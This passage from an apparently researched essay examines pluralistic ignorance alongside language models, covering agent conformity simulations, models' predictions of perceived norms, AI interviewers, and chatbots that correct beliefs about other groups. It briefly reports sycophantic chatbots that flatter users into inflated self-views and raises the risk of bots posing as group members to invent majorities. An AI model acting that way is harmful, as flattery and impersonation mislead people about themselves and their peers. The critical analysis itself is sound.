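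Scoring by word list may also misclassify mixed opinions. Opponents in the leaf blower discussion were assigned the belief that the goal was understandable but the timetable too fast. An agent that honestly said so might use as many approving words as critical ones. Scoring the private answers with the same word list could show how often this happened. If many of those answers also came out neutral or favorable, the high rates of public conformity would be partly due to the scoring.

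YS compared the program's scores with human judgments of 100 GPT-4o-mini discussions. The two agreed 82% of the time, but the human judgments put conformity at 70%, compared with the program's 58%, so the program seems to have underestimated conformity for that model. The comparison doesn't show how well the word list works for the other seven models, which may phrase their doubts differently.

#### Did the agents misjudge one another?

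Pluralistic ignorance requires a mistaken belief about the group as well as conformity. After the discussion, YS therefore asked agents from three models to estimate what share of members privately opposed the policy. The true figure was 80%, but the average estimate was 66% for GPT-4o-mini, 49% for GPT-4o and 42% for Kimi.

GPT-4o-mini's agents had a perception gap, but most of them still knew opponents were in the majority. Their error is also no larger than the usual human tendency to guess toward the middle would produce. GPT-4o's result is stronger, because 58% of its agents thought fewer than half of the group opposed the policy, which fits the strict definition of pluralistic ignorance. Kimi's figures contradict each other, because the average estimate could not have been 42% if only 0.1% of Kimi's agents gave an estimate below 50%, as YS reports.

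In the standard version, the instructions had already told opponents that others appeared to support the policy, so these estimates may partly repeat what the agents had read. They may also be a sensible response to the discussion, since an agent that has just heard most speakers support a policy, or at least not oppose it, has some reason to think opposition is rare. The same is true of people, but people can often draw on their own experience of keeping quiet, while the agents' only experience of the group was one short conversation.

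#### Are real groups more fragile?

YS argues that simulations with these models will make social norms look more stable than they are, because human norms can collapse suddenly once somebody speaks up. But the famous collapses are a biased sample, and a human committee might also fail to change course within two rounds of discussion. To compare the models with people, researchers would have to run the same 100 discussions with human participants and the same proportion of opponents.

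Stronger evidence led to fewer cascades with GPT-4o and Llama, which is harder to explain. In another version, the dissenter reported an anonymous poll in which 80% of the group opposed the policy. With GPT-4o, this produced cascades in 25% of discussions, compared with 64% when the dissenter just mentioned several people who privately agreed. Llama's rates were 36% and 47%, and Kimi still had no cascades.

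YS suggests that agents respond more to social signals than to statistics. The agents may instead have doubted one member's unsupported claim to have run a poll, or discussed the poll in neutral terms that the program then scored as conformity. Either way, the result is a reason not to use such agents to predict how people would react to a correction.

### Do models answer differently in front of an audience?

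A simpler experiment gives better evidence that an audience matters. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, asked six models to vote on whether a meeting room should display apples or bananas. They gave each model a private preference for one fruit and told it that other members preferred the other fruit. There was no right answer, so the model couldn't be deferring to people who knew better. The researchers varied one sentence, which described the ballot as either secret or open to the whole group.

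Four of the six models switched to the others' choice more often when the ballot was open, and five did so more often when the vote would count in a performance review. This resembles preference falsification, since the model's stated preference stayed the same and only the audience changed. The outcome was a vote, so measuring it required no list of approving and critical words. But Bito and colleagues did not ask the models what they thought the others privately wanted, so their experiment doesn't test for pluralistic ignorance. A model may also have learned from human writing that people in stories about performance reviews usually go along with their colleagues.

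Models also follow others when no audience is involved. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) asked a model a yes-or-no question about a topic such as green energy. They assigned it an answer, told it that it had given that answer earlier, and told it what share of its peers disagreed. As that share grew, the model kept the assigned answer at first, then switched abruptly. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash typically switched only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, whereas GPT-4o-mini could switch when only a minority did.

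These tipping points resemble Granovetter's thresholds, and they suggest one reason why YS found such different cascade rates. If all 20 agents run on the same model, their thresholds may be similar. A group of people usually includes a few who will join a lone dissenter and others who follow later, but a group of such similar agents may have none that will join the first dissenter. Simulations that mix several models could test this.

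Mehdizadeh and Hilbert recorded only the model's final answer, so a changed answer could mean the model had accepted the majority's view or was just going along with it. Yang and Lee (2026), in *Think-Before-Speak*, distinguished the two by having agents write private notes throughout a simulated town hall meeting about a solar power requirement. At each step, an agent rated how strongly others' statements conflicted with its own opinion, how hostile the meeting seemed to its view and how risky it would be to speak. The program then let one willing agent speak.

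Agents with higher conflict ratings were more likely to want to speak, and agents with higher ratings for hostility and risk were less likely. An increase of 0.1 on the combined scale for hostility and risk, which runs from 0 to 1, cut the odds of wanting to speak by about three quarters. This matches the spiral of silence, in which people who think they are outnumbered stop talking. However, the same model wrote both the ratings and the decision to speak, so the link may only reflect the model keeping its outputs consistent. Yang and Lee say the ratings should not be treated as measures of human psychology.

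Some visible disagreement seems to greatly weaken the pressure to conform. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) found that Llama 3 did much worse on factual questions after seeing other participants agree on a wrong answer, but hardly worse when their answers varied. The number of participants may matter less than their unanimity. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), all the models tested conformed to some extent, but ten other participants often had no more influence than five. The models readily switched to an answer close to their own, but almost never to one they found implausible. Willer and colleagues saw a similar limit in people, who would not praise wine that plainly tasted of vinegar.

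*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that such conformity does not yet amount to a norm, because in most of these experiments the other participants are only lines of text and cannot react. It proposes studying groups in which agents can reward or punish disagreement, and comparing models before and after developers train them to follow instructions. That training has reduced conformity in several models, which suggests that it comes at least partly from the human writing the models first learned from.

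An experiment of this kind could test for pluralistic ignorance more directly if researchers did not assign the private beliefs. They could privately ask each model for its own view many times and use only questions on which its answers are stable. They could then put different models in one group, let them discuss the question and punish one another, and ask each to estimate the others' private answers. If most models publicly defended a rule they had rejected in private, and estimated that the others sincerely supported it, the resemblance to the Syracuse fraternities would no longer depend on a belief written into the prompt.

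## How AI could reveal or correct misjudged norms

To show that members of a group misjudge one another's views, researchers need to know what they privately think and what they think the others think. Few groups have answered questions about both, because good surveys are expensive. AI systems could help by predicting where people misjudge one another, interviewing them privately, and telling them the results.

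### Predicting what people think others think

Powdthavee and Geiger asked four language models to predict answers from Gallup's climate survey. For each of the survey's 125 countries, the models estimated people's average guess of how many others would contribute 1% of their income. The fullest prompt described the country's people, economy and climate, and gave the share who had said they would contribute. For Argentina, that share was 62.2%, while the actual average guess was about 38%.

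The most accurate model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, missed the average guess by about 5 percentage points. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick missed by 7, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash by 13 to 15. The perception gaps calculated from Claude's predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with the real ones. (Both sets of gaps use the same survey figure for actual support, which may make the correlation look better than the predictions were.)

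A simple regression, which is a formula fitted to countries where the answer is already known, did about as well as Claude with the same information, missing by 4.8 points compared with Claude's 4.6. A language model has the advantage that nobody has to survey other countries first to fit a formula. But on a subject that nobody has surveyed, there would also be no figure for actual support to put in the prompt.

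When the prompt gave only the country's name, Claude's error was 7.6 points and Llama's was 8.1. Adding actual support to the prompt reduced both errors to about 5.4 points. It made the other two models less accurate, because their predictions of people's guesses followed actual support more closely than the real guesses do.

An error of 7.6 points is less impressive than it sounds. The regression explained 59% of the variation between countries and still missed by 4.8 points. If its errors follow a bell curve, a program that gave the worldwide average for every country would miss by roughly

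4.8 / √(1 − 0.59) = 7.5 points

Given only a country's name, Claude did no better than if it had used the worldwide average guess, about 43%, for every country. That average is still useful, and Gemini's 13-point error suggests that it lacked even this information.

All four models were less accurate for poorer countries and for those where fewer people use the internet, probably because they were trained on less text about those countries. The models' ranking also depended on the subject. On 24 questions about American climate policies, Llama's estimates were off by 3.7 points on average and Claude's by 8.3.

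Gallup's results came out in early 2024, before the training data of Claude and Llama ended, so the models may have memorized them. Powdthavee and Geiger tested this by altering the prompts. Attaching the wrong country's name to the data barely changed the errors, which suggests that the models were not recalling each country's result. Removing the figure for actual support raised Claude's error by 1.5 points and Llama's by 2.2. But replacing the figure with a false one, such as 15% for a country where most people were willing, raised Claude's error by only 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. A model that relied heavily on the figure should have made much larger errors. The tests make simple recall unlikely, but they don't show how Claude arrived at its estimates.

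The researchers tested these models between November 2025 and January 2026, and even then the models were small or older ones. Newer models may predict better, but they are also more likely to have been trained on the survey's results. A fair test would use an unpublished survey.

### Actual opinion or the common misconception?

Powdthavee and Geiger told the models what people thought and asked them to predict what people guessed others thought. A chatbot user is more likely to simply ask whether most Argentinians would pay for climate action. In the survey, 62% said they would, but many of the people who wrote the model's training text would have guessed far less. A model might be able to predict both the actual share and people's guesses, and still give the guess when asked what is normal.

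Most tests of how well models predict norms can't detect this mistake. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), GPT-4.5 predicted how appropriate people would find the behavior in 555 everyday scenarios, and its predictions accounted for 89% of the variation in average ratings. But people probably judge one another's views on most everyday behavior fairly well, so a model that reported what people believe others think would score as well as one that reported what people actually think. To tell the two apart, researchers have to choose subjects on which people are known to misjudge each other's opinions, and ask the model for both the actual and the perceived opinion.

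*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) came close to such a test. It examined whether a model playing a Democrat answers as Democrats do or as Republicans imagine they do. Models given only a short description, such as age, education and party, did not reproduce the differences between how people see their own party and the other one. Giving the models long, interview-style life stories brought their answers up to 87% closer to those of real people. But the study mainly covered misjudgments about a rival party, whereas pluralistic ignorance concerns one's own group.

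The Princeton drinking study would suit the purpose better, since it measured both students' own comfort with drinking and their estimates of the average student's comfort. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026) uses the study's questions to evaluate simulated people. But textbooks and papers have retold the study for thirty years, so a model could reproduce the results from descriptions in its training data.

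Results from a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, hint that a model can recognize a study without reproducing what it found about people's views. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) asked the model about the American climate experiment by Andre and colleagues. It recognized the experiment in all 20 attempts, but in the formal test it never reproduced the published figure for what Americans think, 79%. Missing that figure doesn't show that the model had absorbed the public's misconception, because its answers would also have to fall near the 61% that participants in the original experiment had guessed.

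### Do people tell an AI what they really think?

People might be more honest with a program, even a simple one, than with a person, because a program can't think less of them. *Why do survey respondents disclose more when computers ask the questions?* notes that people report more sensitive information when they fill out a survey themselves than when an interviewer questions them. An anonymous form may therefore already provide most of the privacy that an AI interviewer could.

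An AI interviewer can ask follow-up questions, which could clear up some ambiguities in earlier surveys. For example, it could ask a man who says he would give 1% of his income whether he would still do so if nobody else did. It could ask a Saudi husband who thinks women should be allowed to work whether he would like his own wife to.

AI interviewers get people to write more. Geiecke and Jaravel (2025), in *Conversations at Scale*, found that Americans wrote 142% more words about what gives their lives meaning when an AI interviewed them than when they filled in blank text boxes. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with either an AI or a trained human interviewer about times they had needed help with their studies, including times when they hadn't asked for it. Students wrote about 65% more to the AI, but it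 also asked more than twice as many questions. Their answers were about equally specific, though the study was too small to rule out a substantial difference. Only students talking to the AI skipped questions, perhaps because refusing a program feels less rude.

None of these measures shows whether people were honest. A student can write three paragraphs about why he never asks for help and leave out the embarrassing reason.

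Many people say they would rather confide in a machine. Xavier Jaravel told Fast Company Middle East that half of his respondents would choose an AI for a similar interview, about 15% would choose a person and the rest had no preference. He attributed this to their feeling that an AI does not judge them. The preference was weaker in *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025), where 14 of 64 people found it easier to confide in a chatbot, 6 preferred a person and 44 saw no great difference.

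Some studies suggest that people don't always disclose more to an AI. In *MimiTalk* (2025), interviewees shared more specific negative experiences with human interviewers than with the AI. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which people revealed more to a chatbot when they believed it was a person. If fear of judgment were the main obstacle to disclosure, they should have revealed less. In *InterviewPlayground* (2026), people who disclosed little were especially uncomfortable when AI interviewers asked for details about subjects such as discrimination, and people like these are the most important to reach in a survey of hidden opinion.

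Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* describes an experiment in which 2,243 American adults either discussed immigration and tariffs with a chatbot or answered an ordinary survey. The chatbot got more information from participants, but the study also found that such interviews may shape the opinions they are meant to record. If the purpose is to tell a group what it already thinks, it may be safer to record a simple answer before asking for reasons.

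The best way to test whether people answer honestly is to compare what they say with something they do in secret. Imagine a company whose employees will soon vote by secret ballot on whether to keep its Saturday meetings. Before the vote, researchers randomly assign three groups of 100 employees to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or an anonymous form. In the ballot, 70% vote against the meetings.

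| How employees answered | Said they opposed the meetings |
|---|---|
| Human interviewer | 45% |
| AI interviewer | 60% |
| Anonymous form | 68% |

In this invented case, the AI does better than the person but no better than the form, and its 8-point difference from the form could be chance. Geiecke and Jaravel cite research that comes somewhat closer to this standard, where people's answers to an AI about investing predicted their choices in a survey eight months later. But few people have reason to hide their views on the stock market from their neighbors.

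### Chatbots that change beliefs about others

A chatbot can correct some of the mistakes people make about a rival group. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) asked 500 American Democrats and Republicans to answer six questions about environmentally friendly consumption and to guess how a typical member of the other party would answer. The average Republican moderately supported green products, but Democrats thought the average Republican opposed them. Each participant then spent ten minutes asking a chatbot about environmental policy. The chatbot's only instruction was to answer as a typical member of the other party.

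Afterward, participants' estimates were 0.39 points more accurate on a five-point scale. Democrats, who had been further from the truth, improved more. But this part of the research had no comparison group, and some people may have improved simply because they thought harder when they answered the same questions again.

The chatbots also misrepresented their parties' views. The Republican chatbot scored 3.08 on environmental attitudes, while real Republicans averaged 3.73, so a Democrat who believed it completely would still have guessed 0.64 points too low. The Democratic chatbot was further from real Democrats' views than Republicans' average estimate had been before the chat. Republicans' individual estimates still became slightly more accurate, perhaps because some had guessed far too high and others far too low. The method seems to work best when people's estimates are so wrong that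 even an inaccurate chatbot improves them.

Lira Luttges and colleagues used comparison groups to test other effects. In one experiment, 1,069 people chose between talking to a real member of the other party and spending three minutes thinking about their own death. Of those who had first discussed immigration with such a chatbot, 67% chose to talk, compared with 61% of those who had discussed cats and dogs with one. In another experiment, Democrats felt warmer toward Republicans right after the chat, but only about a fifth of the effect remained a week later. The follow-up measured warmth, so it doesn't show whether more accurate beliefs last longer.

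To correct pluralistic ignorance, the chatbot would have to describe the user's own group, and imitating a typical colleague would be a weak basis for that. It would be better to give the chatbot real survey results and let people question them. A heavy drinker who doubts his college's poster could ask who answered the survey and whether they had any reason to lie.

Such a chatbot would also have to contradict its users when they are wrong. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments in which people discussed politics with chatbots, some of them instructed to affirm the users' views. The flattery distorted how people compared themselves with others. A flattering chatbot could make someone who already thinks he is more tolerant than his neighbors even surer of it.

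AI could also run group discussions. Shao and colleagues examine an experiment in which a language model facilitated discussions among people who each held different pieces of information. The experiment measured the model's effect as a number of facts, about 2.9, so it concerns how groups pool information rather than what members believe about one another's opinions. Researchers could test the effect on those beliefs by adapting Schroeder and Prentice's hour-long sessions on drinking. They could randomly assign new students to a session led by an older student, a session led by an AI, or no session. They would then measure what the students think of drinking, what they believe others think, and how varied they believe those views are.

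### What a system would need

A system that advises a group about its norms should separately record what members do, what they privately want and what they think the others want. Here is what it might store about an office of 40 people.

| Record | Source | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Attendance lists | November 2026 | 36 of 40 come to the Saturday meetings |
| Private attitude | Anonymous ballot | November 3, 2026 | 9 of the 30 who answered want to keep them |
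| Second-order belief | Same ballot | November 3, 2026 | On average, the 30 guessed that 65% want to keep them |

If a manager asks whether staff support the meetings, the system should base its answer on the ballot. If it has only the attendance lists, it should report that most people come and that nobody has asked them what they want. A system that stored all three results as evidence of "the office norm" could easily report the 90% attendance as support.

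The system should also report how uncertain its answer is. Ten people didn't return the ballot. If all ten want to keep the meetings, support is 19 out of 40, or 47.5%, and if none do, it is 9 out of 40, or 22.5%. Either way, most of the office does not want them. If 12 people had voted to keep them instead of 9, support could be anywhere from 30% to 55%, and the system should report that the ballots don't show which side has the majority.

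Survey dates matter because opinions change, as opinions about women's work in fish farming did in Bangladesh. A language model trained on many articles about an older survey and few about a newer one may present the old figure as current.

### Simulated respondents

Organizations may be tempted to stop surveying real people because models can imitate respondents cheaply. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) warns of the ethical risks of replacing people's opinions with synthetic ones. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, finds a persistent mismatch between models' answers and the distribution of human opinion, although careful prompting and further training can reduce it. Researchers still need answers from a particular group to know whether these methods have reduced the mismatch for that group.

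Simulations of corrections can look more accurate than they are. Shao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 play the participants in two climate experiments, one by Andre and colleagues and one by Geiger and colleagues. They gave the model each person's earlier answers and had it respond with and without the correction. In three of four comparisons, the simulated change in people's intentions was close enough to the real change to pass an equivalence test. But the real changes were so small that a program that always predicted no change would have passed all four tests.

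The correction moved real participants' beliefs about others by 0.351 standard deviations and simulated participants' by 0.065, less than a fifth as much. Anyone who had relied on the simulation would have concluded that the correction had barely changed these beliefs. The researchers chose to emphasize this comparison only after seeing the data.

Powdthavee and Geiger propose a more modest use, in which researchers use models to identify where misjudgments are probably large, then survey those places. A wrong prediction would waste some of the survey budget, but it would not give anyone false information about their neighbors. Announcing even an accurate simulation to a group would be a poor idea. An employee who learns that 21 colleagues voted against the Saturday meetings knows that 21 people may back him up, but a model's prediction that they would vote that way gives him no such assurance.

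### Exposed dissenters and invented majorities

A system that collects private opinions can also expose who holds them. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), participants talked to ChatGPT through their own accounts, so the researchers could not control how the platform stored the conversations. Guven and colleagues kept their interviews away from outside companies by running a small model on their own computers, but this would not reassure an employee whose employer owns the computer.

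Removing names may not be enough either. Someone explaining in an interview why they dislike Saturday meetings may mention a sick parent or a second job that only one person in the office has. Even totals can reveal how someone voted. If the office displays a running count that stands at 9 in favor out of 29 votes on Monday and 9 out of 30 on Tuesday, anyone who knows that Maria voted on Tuesday knows that she opposes the meetings. The system should publish results only once, after voting closes, and should not break them down by small teams.

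Whoever runs the system could also invent a majority. A false chart might have influenced the husbands in Riyadh as much as the true one did. Chatbots could pose as members of the group. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), people who had a bot among their peers were more likely than others to say that their peers' ratings had changed their minds. That study aimed to make beliefs more accurate, but others could use the same influence to mislead.

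An operator can mislead people without lying. A manager could, for example, ask ten questions and accurately report only the two convenient answers. Committing in advance to publish every question and result would prevent this, and an outside body could hold the original answers and check the totals.

Members could check the count if each received a random code and the office published every code beside its answer. Anyone whose answer had been altered would notice. But a manager could then demand an employee's code and look up their answer, so the ballot would no longer be secret. The Ethiopian savings groups avoided this problem by voting with chips, because the men watched the count but no chip showed who had put it there.
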